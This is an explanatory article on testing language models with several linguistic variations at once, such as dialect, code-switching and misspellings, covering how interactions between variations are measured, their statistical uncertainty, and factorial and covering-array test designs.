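# Testing language models on several linguistic variations at once

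## What is compositional robustness testing, and why not test one variation at a time?

Compositional robustness testing checks whether a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and many translation tools, still gives the correct answer when a tester changes an input in several ways at once. The changes must leave the correct answer the same. Most robustness tests make one kind of change at a time, but people often combine several when they write. A student in Singapore, for example, may use local grammar, a Malay word and a mistyped word in a single line.

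Take a school arithmetic problem. Paisley ran 4 miles. Reggie ran five times as far as Paisley, and 3 miles farther than Lynn. How far did Lynn run? Here is that last question in five versions:

| Version | Question | Dialect grammar | Code-switching | Misspelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | How many miles did Lynn run? | absent | absent | absent |
| Dialect grammar | Lynn run how many miles? | present | absent | absent |
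| Code-switched | Berapa miles did Lynn run? | absent | present | absent |
| Misspelled | How many miels did Lynn run? | absent | absent | present |
| All three | Lynn run berapa miels? | present | present | present |

*FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard wording and the dialect wording, which is in Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore. The other three versions are illustrations that follow the same pattern. "Berapa" is Malay for "how many", and "miels" is "miles" with two letters swapped. The answer to all five versions is 17 miles.

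A variation is any departure from the standard written form. A perturbation is a controlled edit that introduces a variation into a test input and should leave the correct answer unchanged. A factor is a variation under test, and its levels are the forms or strengths it can take, including "absent". A condition is one choice of level for every factor, so each row of the table is a condition. Three factors with two levels each make eight conditions. The table omits the three that pair two variations: "Lynn run berapa miles?", "Lynn run how many miels?" and "Berapa miels did Lynn run?". A factor can have more than two levels. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, injected typing errors at three rates, so that factor has four levels, including "none".

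Image recognition researchers used the term "compositional robustness" before it was applied to language models. In *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness* (2023), a model trains on clean images and images with one of six corruptions, then classifies images with two to six corruptions combined, in 160 different compositions. Testers of language models usually don't control the training text, which may already contain any mixture of variations, so "compositional" describes only the test input, not the training data.

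### The kinds of variation

A dialect is a variety of a language with systematic patterns of its own. *Natural Language Processing for Dialects of a Language* (2024), a survey, uses the word for national varieties and sociolects (the varieties of particular social groups) as well as regional speech. Dialects can differ in grammar and vocabulary as well as accent. *Saar-Voice* (2026), which presents a collection of recordings in the dialect of Saarbrücken in Germany, lists differences from standard German in articles, adjective endings and vocabulary. For example, a potato is a "Grumbier" instead of a "Kartoffel", and the pavement is a "Troddwaa", from the French "trottoir". Dialect writing also records sound distinctions that standard German spelling does not show.

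A spelling is an error only if it breaks a norm, and many dialects have no spelling norm. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Machine Translation Metrics on Dialects Without Standard Orthography* (2023) studies Swiss German and notes that dialects of Arabic and Italian also lack a standard spelling, as English once did. Two Swiss German writers may spell the same word differently by ear, and both spellings are acceptable. Even standard languages can allow more than one spelling, such as "organised" and "organized". A tester who labels dialect spellings as typos is therefore treating a community's ordinary writing as errors.

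*TextFlint* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes several kinds of error: common misspellings ("difinately"), random changes to a letter ("Irland") and slips to a neighbouring key ("worf" for "word"). A writer who thinks "difinately" is correct will repeat it, but a keyboard slip depends on where the keys lie and may never recur.

The English of second-language learners is more like a dialect than a set of typing errors, because it differs from the standard systematically. Liu and colleagues describe simplified syntax, altered word order and structures carried over from the first language. In one of their examples, the articles are missing and a verb disagrees with its subject. The pattern depends on the writer's first language and level of English. A typing error leaves the grammar intact but changes a word's spelling, which affects how the model's software splits the text into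 tokens, the words or parts of words that the model processes.

Code-switching is the use of two or more languages in one utterance or conversation. Some linguists reserve the term for switches between sentences and call a switch inside a clause code-mixing, but *Code Mixologist* (2026), a guide to building models for such text, notes that many people use the two terms interchangeably. When speakers switch inside a clause, one language, called the matrix language, supplies the grammatical frame and the other supplies some of the words. In "Berapa miles did Lynn run?" the frame is English. Bilinguals tend to switch where the two languages have the same word order, and they avoid switching between a root and its ending, so they would not add the Spanish ending "-iendo" to the English verb "eat". Inserting foreign words into a sentence at random therefore does not reproduce the way bilinguals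 code-switch.

Transliteration means writing a language in a script other than its usual one, for example Hindi in Latin letters. Spelling then varies too, because writers choose their own renderings of the sounds. *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026) reports that when models wrote mixed Bengali and English in Latin letters, they often spelled "apple" as "apel", after the Bengali pronunciation. Which factor a tester puts "apel" under depends on whether it is treated as a misspelled English word or as an English word borrowed into Bengali and then transliterated back into Latin letters.

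Some variations rarely occur alone. According to *Beyond Monolingual Assumptions* (2025), a survey of research on code-switched text, romanised forms such as Hinglish (Hindi mixed with English) and Arabizi (Arabic in Latin letters) dominate informal digital communication and have phonetic and non-standard spellings. A test sentence that switches language but keeps perfectly standard spelling is therefore unlike what these writers normally produce.

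### Testing along one axis

Testers usually start with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. They perturb every question along one axis and report the model's score, then return to the clean questions to test the next axis. Moradi and Samwald (2021) did this with 14 perturbations in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*. On a task that sorts questions by type, RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, scored 93.1 on the clean questions. It scored 60.5 on questions with common misspellings ("a florescent bulb") and 89.5 on questions whose verbs disagreed in number with their subjects ("What do a barometer measure?"). The results don't include a score for questions with both errors, such as "What kind of gas are in a florescent bulb?"

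Two software tools did much to shape the practice. CheckList, introduced by Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), organizes tests in a matrix of linguistic capabilities and test types, and reports a failure rate for each test. These include "invariance" tests, in which an edit such as swapping two letters should leave the model's output unchanged. TextFlint, by Gui and colleagues, offers 80 transformations and can chain them, but by default it runs each one separately and reports the resulting change in score.

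Newer benchmarks study a single kind of variation in more depth. *DIALECTBENCH* (Faisal, Ahia and colleagues, 2024) gathers ten text tasks covering 281 language varieties, because most benchmarks contain only the standard ones. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) compares the effects of typing errors across languages. English was among the languages that lost the least performance, while Russian still lost 11.9% with Google's Gemma models, despite its plentiful training text.

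FLUKE is the most useful of these to examine because it tests dialect, spelling and many other variations with one procedure. Otmakhova and colleagues defined 17 types of modification, including changes to spelling, capitals, punctuation, word formation, sentence structure, negation, discourse markers, length, old-fashioned wording and place-specific names, as well as the use of casual style and Singlish. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the modified texts. The team discarded those that had changed more than intended, and people then checked whether the rest still had a clear answer. This left about 100 modified inputs for each type on each task.

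The team tested models on six tasks. Four are classification tasks: finding named entities, deciding whom a pronoun refers to (coreference), spotting a contradiction in a dialogue, and judging sentiment. The other two are school arithmetic and following instructions, for which the team used only 13 of the modification types. The team tested eight models on the classification tasks, from the small BERT of 2018 to GPT-5, and also tested the five large ones on arithmetic and following instructions.

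The team kept the changes minimal on purpose, so that they could attribute a difference in performance to one linguistic feature. Their score compares each original input with its modified partner. If *oᵢ* is 1 when the model answers original *i* correctly and 0 when it does not, and *mᵢ* is the same for the modified version, then over *N* pairs

*U* = (100 / *N*) · Σ |*mᵢ* − *oᵢ*|.

*U* is the percentage of inputs on which correctness changed, in either direction. (For named entities, where an answer can be partly right, it is the average size of the change.) These are some of the averages over models:

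| Modification | Named entities | Coreference | Dialogue | Sentiment | Arithmetic | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 5.0 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 5.8 |
| Capitals | 11.5 | 7.6 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 9.1 |
| Active to passive | 7.7 | 26.2 | 6.6 | 6.8 | 2.6 | 9.8 |
| Singlish | 8.5 | 15.8 | 11.1 | 6.5 | 3.0 | 12.8 |
| Negation | 7.4 | 24.4 | 30.0 | 19.1 | 12.8 | 23.2 |

The effect of a variation depends on the task. Turning active sentences into passive ones changed about a quarter of the coreference results but under 3% of the arithmetic results, which makes sense because the passive reorders the people a pronoun might refer to. Capitalization matters most for named entity recognition, where models use it as a cue. A developer who tested Singlish only on arithmetic would miss the problems it causes in coreference.

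Negation often changes the meaning of a sentence, so it is often not a perturbation in the sense used above. In one FLUKE problem, a class has 12 boys and 12 girls, and a third of the girls and a quarter of the boys are on the varsity team, so 17 pupils are not on it. Adding "not" to the sentence about the team changes the correct answer to 7. Otmakhova and colleagues corrected the expected answers in such cases, so the score is fair, but it measures whether a model responds correctly to a change in meaning, while dialect and spelling tests measure whether it still answers correctly when only the form changes.

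The scores are also a limited guide to the effect of each single variation. With 100 inputs, one model's score of 10 has a confidence interval from roughly 5 to 17, so small gaps between models mean little. The averages hide some large gaps. On coreference in Singlish, GPT-5 scored 2.9 and the much older GPT-2 scored 26.9. *U* counts corrected errors as well as new ones, so a score of 10 could mean ten new errors, or five new errors and five corrected ones, which would leave accuracy unchanged. Singlish is the only dialect in the set, and even it combines several kinds of variation, so what counts as a single variation depends on how the tester defines it. Changing "He would not say no" to "He dun wan say no" alters both grammar and spelling, and the Singlish version of the running problem contains "kaki", a word of Malay origin.

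### What the separate scores leave open

If a score falls after an edit that changed only the spelling, the spelling caused the fall. Testing one variation at a time also takes far fewer tests than running every combination, because FLUKE's 17 modifications, each switched on or off, would make 131,072 conditions. But using the separate scores to predict performance for real users assumes that they also predict what happens when variations occur together. On arithmetic, the average *U* was 3.0 for Singlish and 0.8 for spelling errors. Singlish with spelling errors may well come out low too, but neither number establishes this. Liu and colleagues give a reason for doubt in the case of learners' English. Its grammar and word choice shift in systematic ways, while typing errors alter the written form of words, so the two together could produce failures that neither produces alone.

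A model's average scores on single variations may not predict its average score when they are combined. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly in clean text, 85% in dialect and 84% with misspellings. Adding the two losses predicts 79% for both together. The true figure might be 83% if the misspellings mostly affect questions the model already got wrong in dialect, or 65% if the model relied on correct spelling to understand the unfamiliar grammar.

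Adding up the effects of single variations can also predict the average correctly but be wrong about individual inputs. Suppose a model answers 100 clean questions correctly, dialect breaks five of them, and misspelling breaks six others. Both together break eleven, as addition predicts, but these need not be the same eleven. The model might now get four of the original failures right by luck and fail four questions that it answered correctly in clean text, with dialect alone and with misspellings alone. To find those four new failures, a tester has to follow each question through every condition, since the average for the combination is the same whether or not they exist.

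## How can one tell that two variations interact?

To find out whether two variations interact, a tester needs the model's accuracy in four conditions: clean text, variation A alone, variation B alone, and both together. The loss from a condition is the clean accuracy minus the accuracy in that condition. Liu and colleagues, whose study of learners' English supplies the example below, define the interaction term as

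δ = (loss from A + loss from B) − loss from both.

In terms of accuracies, δ = clean − A − B + both. If δ is zero, the combined loss equals the sum of the separate losses. If δ is positive, the combined loss is smaller than that sum (subadditive), and if δ is negative, it is larger (superadditive).

These are ChatGPT-5.2's accuracies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The second-language English imitates that of beginners whose first language is Arabic. The typing errors are at a rate of 0.7, the highest in the study.

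| | No typing errors | Typing errors |
|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 85.7% | 80.8% |
| Second-language English | 68.8% | 64.1% |

Second-language English lowers the score by 16.9 points, typing errors lower it by 4.9, and the two together lower it by 21.6. The separate losses sum to 21.8, so δ is 0.2 points. Equivalently, δ is the difference between the 4.9 points lost to typing errors in standard English and the 4.7 lost to them in second-language English.

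A combination can do worse than either variation alone without any interaction, because the separate losses may simply add up. Here the combination scores 4.7 points below second-language English, which is almost exactly what adding the losses predicts. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for robot-control models, measures the combination's score relative to the weakest single condition and warns that a negative value does not by itself establish an interaction. Some of its results, however, are too extreme for addition to explain. In two cases, a pair of perturbations that each left the success rate at 69.6% or higher together reduced it to between 9.2% and 12.9%. Because success without perturbations can't exceed 100%, each perturbation alone lowered it by at most 30.4 points, so adding the two losses would leave a success rate of at least 39.2%.

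### Three rules, three predictions

Adding the losses is only one way to predict the combined result. Suppose instead that each variation spoils a fixed share of the answers the model would otherwise get right, and that the two do so independently. Second-language English preserves 80.3% of ChatGPT's correct answers (68.8 / 85.7) and typing errors preserve 94.3%, so together they should preserve 75.7% of them. This is the multiplicative rule:

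predicted joint accuracy = (accuracy under A × accuracy under B) / clean accuracy.

A third rule uses odds, the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. Each variation multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, which is the same as adding on the scale of log-odds. The three rules give these predictions for the example, where the observed accuracy was 64.1%:

| Rule | Calculation | Prediction | Observed minus predicted |
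|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 85.7 − 16.9 − 4.9 | 63.9% | +0.2 |
| Multiplicative | 68.8 × 80.8 / 85.7 | 64.9% | −0.8 |
| Log-odds | odds of 2.21 × 4.21 / 5.99 = 1.55 | 60.8% | +3.3 |

Accuracy on the combination is slightly higher than the additive rule predicts, slightly lower than the multiplicative rule predicts, and clearly higher than the log-odds rule predicts, so the sign of the interaction depends on the rule. When both variations lower accuracy, the multiplicative prediction is always higher than the additive one, by the product of the two losses divided by clean accuracy, which is 1.0 point here. Any result between these two predictions counts as subadditive under the additive rule and worse than independent under the multiplicative rule.

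Studies use different rules and don't always label them clearly. In *MedDialBench*, Luo, Jiang and Wu (2026) tested how well models diagnose simulated patients who behave in unhelpful ways. They report an observed-to-expected ratio, which is the observed joint accuracy divided by the multiplicative prediction. They call a ratio near 1 additive and a ratio below 1 superadditive, although the baseline is a product. For patients who both withheld information and dominated the conversation, the ratio was 1.09, which they count as additive. Averaged over the five models, the separate losses were 9.9 and 8.2 points and the combined loss was 11.5. The combined loss is 6.6 points less than the sum of the separate losses (δ = 6.6), so the effect is well short of additive in the ordinary sense.

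*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports interactions in percentage points. Negative values indicate superadditive effects, as they do for δ. Each prompt constraint alone either helped GPT-4o-mini or made almost no difference, but with the constraints combined, the model scored 12.2 points below the additive prediction.

Whether two factors interact can depend on the scale used to measure their effects. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, discuss a study of lung cancer in which smokers had 21.7 times the risk of people exposed to neither smoke nor asbestos, people exposed only to asbestos had 10.2 times the risk, and people exposed to both had 43.1 times. The joint risk was far below the 221.3 predicted by multiplying the separate risks. It was somewhat above the 30.9 predicted by adding the excess risks, though not significantly.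 Berrington de González and Cox write that knowledge of the biology rarely settles which scale is right, and they choose the scale that suits the study's purpose. The original researchers wanted to know whether asbestos workers needed special help to stop smoking, which depends on the number of extra cancers, so the additive scale was appropriate.

For the same reason, the additive rule is better suited to a developer who wants to know how many extra wrong answers users will get. The multiplicative rule is better suited to testing whether two variations cause wrong answers independently. Readers can apply either rule if a study publishes all four accuracies.

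Some interactions remain under any change of scale. Berrington de González and Cox call an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome makes the effects additive, and they point out that no transformation can remove a reversal. For example, if typing errors lowered accuracy in standard English but raised it in dialect, the two variations would interact under every rule in the table.

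A tester may also choose a rule without noticing, by choosing a statistical model. *Choosing statistical models to assess biological interaction as a departure from additivity* (Richardson and colleagues, 2023) explains that the interaction term in a linear binomial model tests for a departure from additivity. In a log-binomial model it tests whether the probabilities multiply, and in a logistic model it tests whether the odds do. The log-binomial prediction also depends on whether the tester models right answers or wrong ones. Second-language English multiplies ChatGPT's error rate by 2.18 and typing errors multiply it by 1.34, so together they predict 41.9% errors, an accuracy of only 58.1%. *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors* (2020) proves that when two factors multiply a risk, their joint effect is greater than additive. When two variations lower accuracy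 multiplicatively, their joint effect is smaller than additive, so results from medical statistics need care when applied to test scores.

### Floors, saturation and shared weak points

A positive δ can result from guessing. MMLU offers four options per question, so a model that guesses gets about 25% right. If a model scores 70% on clean text and 40% under each variation, the additive rule predicts 10% for both together. A model that can no longer understand the questions would still score about 25%, which gives a δ of 15 points. The multiplicative rule predicts 22.9% and the log-odds rule 16.0%, so guessing would exceed these predictions too. *ToolRobustBench* (2026), which tests models that operate software tools, gives a similar warning about its own measure. A floor effect can make a mixed perturbation appear no harder than the weaker of its parts, even if the model is not more robust.

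Losses can also level off before accuracy reaches the floor, which Liu and colleagues call saturation. Meta's LLaMA-3-8B scored 69.2% on clean questions, 47.6% with the same Arabic-background English, 50.1% with the same rate of typing errors and 42.1% with both. The additive rule predicts 28.5% for the combination, the log-odds rule 28.9% and the multiplicative rule 34.5%, so the combined loss is at least 7.6 points smaller than predicted under any of the three. But 42.1% is still the lowest of the four scores, so users who write this way get the least reliable answers.

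One possible reason is that both variations make the model fail the same questions. Suppose a model answers 100 questions correctly, dialect and misspelling each make it fail 20 of them, and combining the two causes no new failures. If both variations affect the same 20 questions, accuracy with both is 80% and δ is 20 points. If the two sets overlap only as much as expected by chance, they share four questions and accuracy is 64%. The losses add up, leaving 60%, only if the sets share no questions.

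Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, separate this overlap from the effect of the combination itself. They tested robot-control models under six perturbations, first one at a time and then all together, and calculated three success rates. *S*(indep) is the product of the success rates in the single tests, *S*(conj) is the share of cases that pass every single test, and *S*(sim) is the success rate with all the perturbations together. Then

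*S*(sim) − *S*(indep) = [*S*(conj) − *S*(indep)] + [*S*(sim) − *S*(conj)].

The first bracket measures overlap, and a tester can calculate it from the single tests alone. The second measures how far success in the combined condition differs from what the case-by-case results of the single tests would predict. When dialect and misspelling break the same 20 questions, the first bracket is 16 points and the second is zero, so overlap accounts for the whole departure from independence. Sawada and Kasahara multiply raw success rates without dividing by clean success, so cases that fail even without a perturbation also add to the overlap.

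### The average and the individual input

The second bracket can itself be zero while many individual results change. Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, who study models that answer questions about images, give a small example. A model answers four requests correctly when both the image and the question are clean. The table shows what happens when a tester changes the image, the question or both, with two possible outcomes for the combination:

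| Request | Image changed | Question changed | Both changed, outcome 1 | Both changed, outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | wrong |
| 2 | right | wrong | wrong | right |
| 3 | wrong | right | right | right |
| 4 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |

Every column has two right answers, so δ is 50 points whichever outcome occurs. But request 1 is the only one that the model answers correctly under each perturbation alone, and the model gets it wrong under the combination only in outcome 2. In that outcome, request 1 is an interaction failure, which is an input that the model answers correctly when clean and under each perturbation alone, but wrongly under the combination.

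In outcome 2, a new success on request 2 hides the new failure on request 1. Sawada and Kasahara found that such cancellation can be large. In one of their tests, 29.0% of the cases had a different result under the combination than the single tests implied, but a statistical test found no significant difference between the rates of new failures and new successes. The figure comes from robots under six simultaneous perturbations, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens with text. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) reports a related problem in language models, where irrelevant material in the prompt flips individual answers while the average stays stable.

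MedDialBench reports both averages and results for individual cases. For the three pairs of behaviours in which the patient did not invent symptoms, the observed-to-expected ratios were between 0.97 and 1.09, so the averages gave little sign of interaction. But of the cases that a model diagnosed correctly with a cooperative patient and with each behaviour alone, it failed on 11.1% to 15.6% when the two behaviours were combined.

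To interpret a failure like this, a tester needs the combined test to contain exactly the same edits as the single tests. Wan and Wang reused the same image files and question strings in both. Text edits are harder to match, because a dialect rewrite may remove the word that contained the typing error. Liu and colleagues applied the same random process to standard and second-language questions, which doesn't guarantee the same errors. This is adequate for comparing averages, but if a particular question fails only in the combined test, it may be because the typing errors hit a more important word than in the typing-error test.

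### Telling an interaction from chance

An interaction is harder to measure than a simple loss. If a model's true accuracy is 70%, a test of 1,000 questions estimates it with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or 1.45 points, by the formula that *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends for right-or-wrong scores. If a tester draws a fresh set of 1,000 questions for each condition, the errors are independent and their variances add. A simple loss involves two accuracies, so its standard error is 2.0 points. The interaction δ involves four, so its standard error is 2.9 points, and a 95% confidence interval extends 5.7 points in each direction.

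Under these assumptions, an interaction would have to be about 8 points for the tester to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a 1-point interaction with the same chance would take about 66,000 questions per condition. In the ChatGPT example, 1,000 independent questions per condition would give an interval for δ from −5.1 to 5.5 points. That interval is wider than the spread of predictions from the three rules, so nobody could tell from such a test whether the δ of 0.2 was positive or negative.

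Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TestifAI*, a framework for estimating robustness to combined perturbations, use a chi-squared test to check for independence. For each combination, the tester takes the accuracy *p* that independence predicts and the accuracy *q* observed on *N* inputs, and calculates

χ² = Σ (*q* − *p*)² / [*p*(1 − *p*) / *N*],

where the sum runs over all the combinations tested. If the perturbations act independently, the result roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per combination. For a single combination, chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time. The approximation requires *N* to be more than nine times the larger of *p*/(1 − *p*) and (1 − *p*)/*p*, which means 17 inputs when *p* is 64.9% but about 900 when *p* is 99%.

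The test is reliable only if the prediction is calculated correctly. To illustrate independence, Arif and colleagues multiply accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8 to get 0.72, without dividing by clean accuracy. That is correct only if the model gets every clean input right, for example because the tester has already removed the ones it gets wrong. In the ChatGPT example, multiplying the raw accuracies predicts 55.6%. With 1,000 questions, χ² would be 29.3, and the tester would report very strong evidence of an interaction. After division by clean accuracy, the prediction is 64.9% and χ² is 0.3, which gives no evidence against independence. The formula also treats *p* as exact, although it is calculated from measured accuracies that have their own errors, so a result close to the threshold deserves little weight.

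Testing many pairs separately also produces false positives. FLUKE's 17 modifications form 136 pairs, and if none of them interacted, separate tests at the 5% level would still flag about seven. A single χ² test over all the pairs avoids those false positives but doesn't identify which pairs interact.

The easiest way to estimate δ more precisely is to use the same questions in all four conditions. A hard question tends to be hard in every condition, so much of its difficulty cancels out when the tester calculates clean − A − B + both for each question and averages the results. If the outcomes in any two conditions have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of δ falls from 2.9 points to 2.0. Miller recommends the same pairing for comparisons between two models. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimates the smallest difference between two models that a tester could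 detect on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. It is about 11 points with unpaired results, 8 with pairing, and between 2 and 4 if the tester also averages over repeated answers.

Results from different versions of the same question are related, so if a tester rewrites 1,000 questions to imitate eight language backgrounds, the 8,000 results contain much less information than results from 8,000 separate questions would. Miller calculated the effect for MGSM, a test that presents 250 mathematics problems in several languages, for a total of 2,500 questions. The standard error was 1.88 times as large when the translations were treated as related as when they were treated as independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for paraphrases by resampling whole questions, which keeps all versions of a question together. It also cites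 a 2026 finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

Language models add another source of error, because they usually pick their words partly at random and so may answer the same question differently each time. Pairing can't cancel this randomness. Wang found that in paired comparisons it usually contributes more noise than the choice of questions does, so repeated runs are often worthwhile. Miller gives an example in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Averaging two answers per question then cuts the variance by a third and averaging four cuts it by half, but more repeats can never cut it by more than two thirds. Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is, because that changes the behaviour under test.

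Open-ended answers may not be possible to mark right or wrong, which leaves no scores to average. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar collect several answers to the original prompt and several to the perturbed one. They compare how similar the original answers are to each other with how similar they are to the perturbed answers. They then shuffle the answers between the two groups many times to estimate how often chance would produce a difference as large as the observed one. This tests whether one perturbation has an effect, and a tester would need to extend it to all four conditions to test for an interaction.

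Randomness matters even more when the tester is counting interaction failures. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering a question correctly in every condition, so that neither variation has any effect. If the tester runs each condition once, the chance that the model answers correctly without the variations and with each one alone, but wrongly with both, is 0.9³ × 0.1, or 7.3%. Out of 1,000 such questions, about 73 would look like interaction failures. MedDialBench ran one dialogue per case, model and configuration, so some of the interaction failures in its 11.1% to 15.6% may be due to chance.

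Repeating the combined test shows which failures are real. Wan and Wang set their models to always output the most likely next word, which removes most of the randomness, and then reran every combined failure of two models along with an equal number of matched passes. About 90% of the failures recurred, while only 0.3% to 0.6% of the passes became failures. Sawada and Kasahara also repeated their tests and found that the rates of new failures and new successes changed by only a few points. This is weaker evidence, because the rates could stay stable even if different cases failed each time.

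## Which test designs find interaction failures without running every combination?

Suppose a developer wants to test four factors at three levels each. Dialect can be absent, light or heavy. The text can stay in one language, switch to another for one word or switch for a whole clause. It can have no misspellings, one or several, and its punctuation can be standard, missing or repeated ("???"). A full factorial design runs every combination, so it has 3⁴ = 81 conditions. With 1,000 questions, the developer has to collect 81,000 answers, and a fifth three-level factor would triple that number.

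Nine conditions are enough to include every pair of levels:

| Row | Dialect | Code-switching | Misspellings | Punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | absent | none | none | standard |
| 2 | absent | word | one | missing |
| 3 | absent | clause | several | repeated |
| 4 | light | none | one | repeated |
| 5 | light | word | several | standard |
| 6 | light | clause | none | missing |
| 7 | heavy | none | several | missing |
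| 8 | heavy | word | none | repeated |
| 9 | heavy | clause | one | standard |

Any two columns contain all nine combinations of their levels exactly once, which makes the design an orthogonal array. Four factors form six pairs, each with nine combinations of levels, for a total of 54 combinations. Each row contains six of them, and the nine rows together contain all 54.

### What nine rows leave open

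The nine rows do not separate the effect of one factor from interactions among the others. Suppose accuracy is 90% in every row except row 8, where heavy dialect and a switched word interact and accuracy falls to 60%. If the developer averages the rows by spelling, accuracy is 80% on text without misspellings (rows 1, 6 and 8) and 90% on text with one misspelling (rows 2, 4 and 9) or several (rows 3, 5 and 7). Correct spelling seems to lower accuracy by 10 points, although spelling had no effect.

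The main effect of a factor is its effect averaged over the levels of the other factors. This design confounds the main effect of spelling with the interaction between dialect and code-switching, so either could produce the same nine results. The other main effects are also confounded with interactions. Estimating the overall average and two differences for each of the four factors uses all nine results, so none are left for estimating interactions.

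The results also don't show which pair caused the failure in row 8. That row combines heavy dialect, a switched word, correct spelling and repeated punctuation, which form six pairs. None of these pairs occurs in any other row, so the eight good results don't rule out any of them as the cause.

The array also has no condition with a single variation. Row 1 is clean, and each of the other eight rows contains exactly three variations. To identify interaction failures, the developer therefore has to add the eight single-variation conditions. If a question passes all of those but fails row 8, the developer can rule out the three pairs that involve correct spelling, because the single-variation tests included them. Testing each of the three remaining pairs in its own condition then shows whether a pair is enough to cause the failure or all three variations are needed. This takes 20 conditions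 instead of 81, but another question may fail in a different row and need different follow-up tests.

### Fractional factorials

A fractional factorial design runs only some of the conditions in the full design, chosen so that it confounds only effects the tester is willing to leave mixed together. For example, with four variations, each either absent or present, the full design has 16 conditions. The eight conditions with an even number of variations form a half fraction: the clean text, the six pairs and the combination of all four.

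In these eight conditions, dialect and code-switching match (both present or both absent) exactly when misspelling and unusual punctuation match. A tester estimates the interaction of two factors by comparing conditions in which they match with conditions in which they don't. In the half fraction, that comparison is the same for both pairs, and its result is the sum of their interactions. If δ is −6 points for the first pair and +6 for the second, the estimate is zero and the tester detects neither interaction.

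The design also confounds the dialect–misspelling interaction with switching–punctuation, and dialect–punctuation with switching–misspelling. It confounds each main effect with the three-way interaction of the other three factors. A tester who assumes that three-way interactions are negligible can therefore estimate all four main effects from eight conditions. The nine-row array allows this only if two-way interactions are negligible as well. To separate the two-way interactions, the tester must add conditions from the other half: the four single variations and the four combinations of three.

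### Triggering failures instead of estimating effects

Testers use factorial designs and their fractions to estimate effects. These designs are balanced, so every condition contributes to every estimate. A tester who only wants to trigger failures can drop the balance, since a combination that breaks the model needs to appear only once. A covering array of strength *t* includes every combination of levels of any *t* factors at least once. The nine-row array above is both an orthogonal array and a covering array of strength 2.

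A covering array can need fewer rows than an orthogonal array when factors have different numbers of levels. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a software system with four settings, two with three options each and two with two options each. Of the 36 combinations, 34 are valid, and a covering array includes every valid pair of options in nine rows. An orthogonal array for the same settings would need all 36 rows, because the number of rows has to be a multiple of 9, 6 and 4.

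The reduction in tests grows quickly with the number of factors. *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Dougherty, Green and Kim, 2023) gives an array that covers all pairs of 15 on-off factors in seven rows, where a full factorial would need 32,768. Eight rows would be enough for the 17 modifications in FLUKE. The seven-row array would be hard to use on text, however, because six of its rows switch on ten factors each (the seventh switches on none), and few sentences would survive ten modifications. A tester who limits each input to two or three variations needs many more rows.

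Testers describe how thorough a suite is by its *t*-way coverage. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define it as

*t*-way coverage = (valid *t*-way combinations in the suite) / (all valid *t*-way combinations).

In the running example there are 54 two-way combinations, 108 three-way combinations and 81 four-way combinations. The nine-row array covers all the pairs but only a third of the triples:

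| Conditions | Two-way coverage | Three-way coverage | Four-way coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 100% | 33% | 11% |
| 27 | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| 81 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

### Do most failures involve only a few factors?

Covering arrays are useful only if most failures depend on few factors. The evidence that they do comes from conventional software. Qin and colleagues cite work by Kuhn and colleagues, who analysed fault reports from several projects and found that two-way tests could detect over 70% of the faults and three-way tests about 90%. A similar study found that six-way tests could detect nearly all faults.

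The figures vary between sources, and testing pairs is not always enough. Dougherty and colleagues cite an estimate that pairwise testing detects only about half of software faults, and that it takes six-way testing to detect more than 99%. In *Towards an Automated Unified Framework to Run Applications for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Ahmed, Pahim and colleagues (2019) tested Qemu, a program that emulates computers, with five settings and 200 combinations. Their two-way suite covered all the pairs but only 50% of the three-way combinations, so it could easily have missed a fault that needed three particular settings.

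The rule also may not carry over to learned models. In conventional software, a fault is often a mistake in code that runs only under certain settings, so the same settings trigger it every time. Jin, Shi and Tsuchiya (2021) assume this in their definitions, under which a test fails if and only if it contains at least one faulty interaction. A language model may fail a test that contains no faulty interaction, or pass one that does. It may answer the same input correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, and Cody and colleagues warn that testing each combination once may therefore be inadequate for machine learning. A third variation can also correct an error that two others cause together, so a covering array would miss the harmful pair if the only row with that pair also contained the third variation.

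Losses in a learned model can also build up gradually. Four mild variations might each make a question slightly harder until the model fails, even though any three of them would not change its answer. The software studies also count faults in code, which a programmer can repair once for all users. A tester of language models counts inputs instead, and each question may have its own set of harmful combinations.

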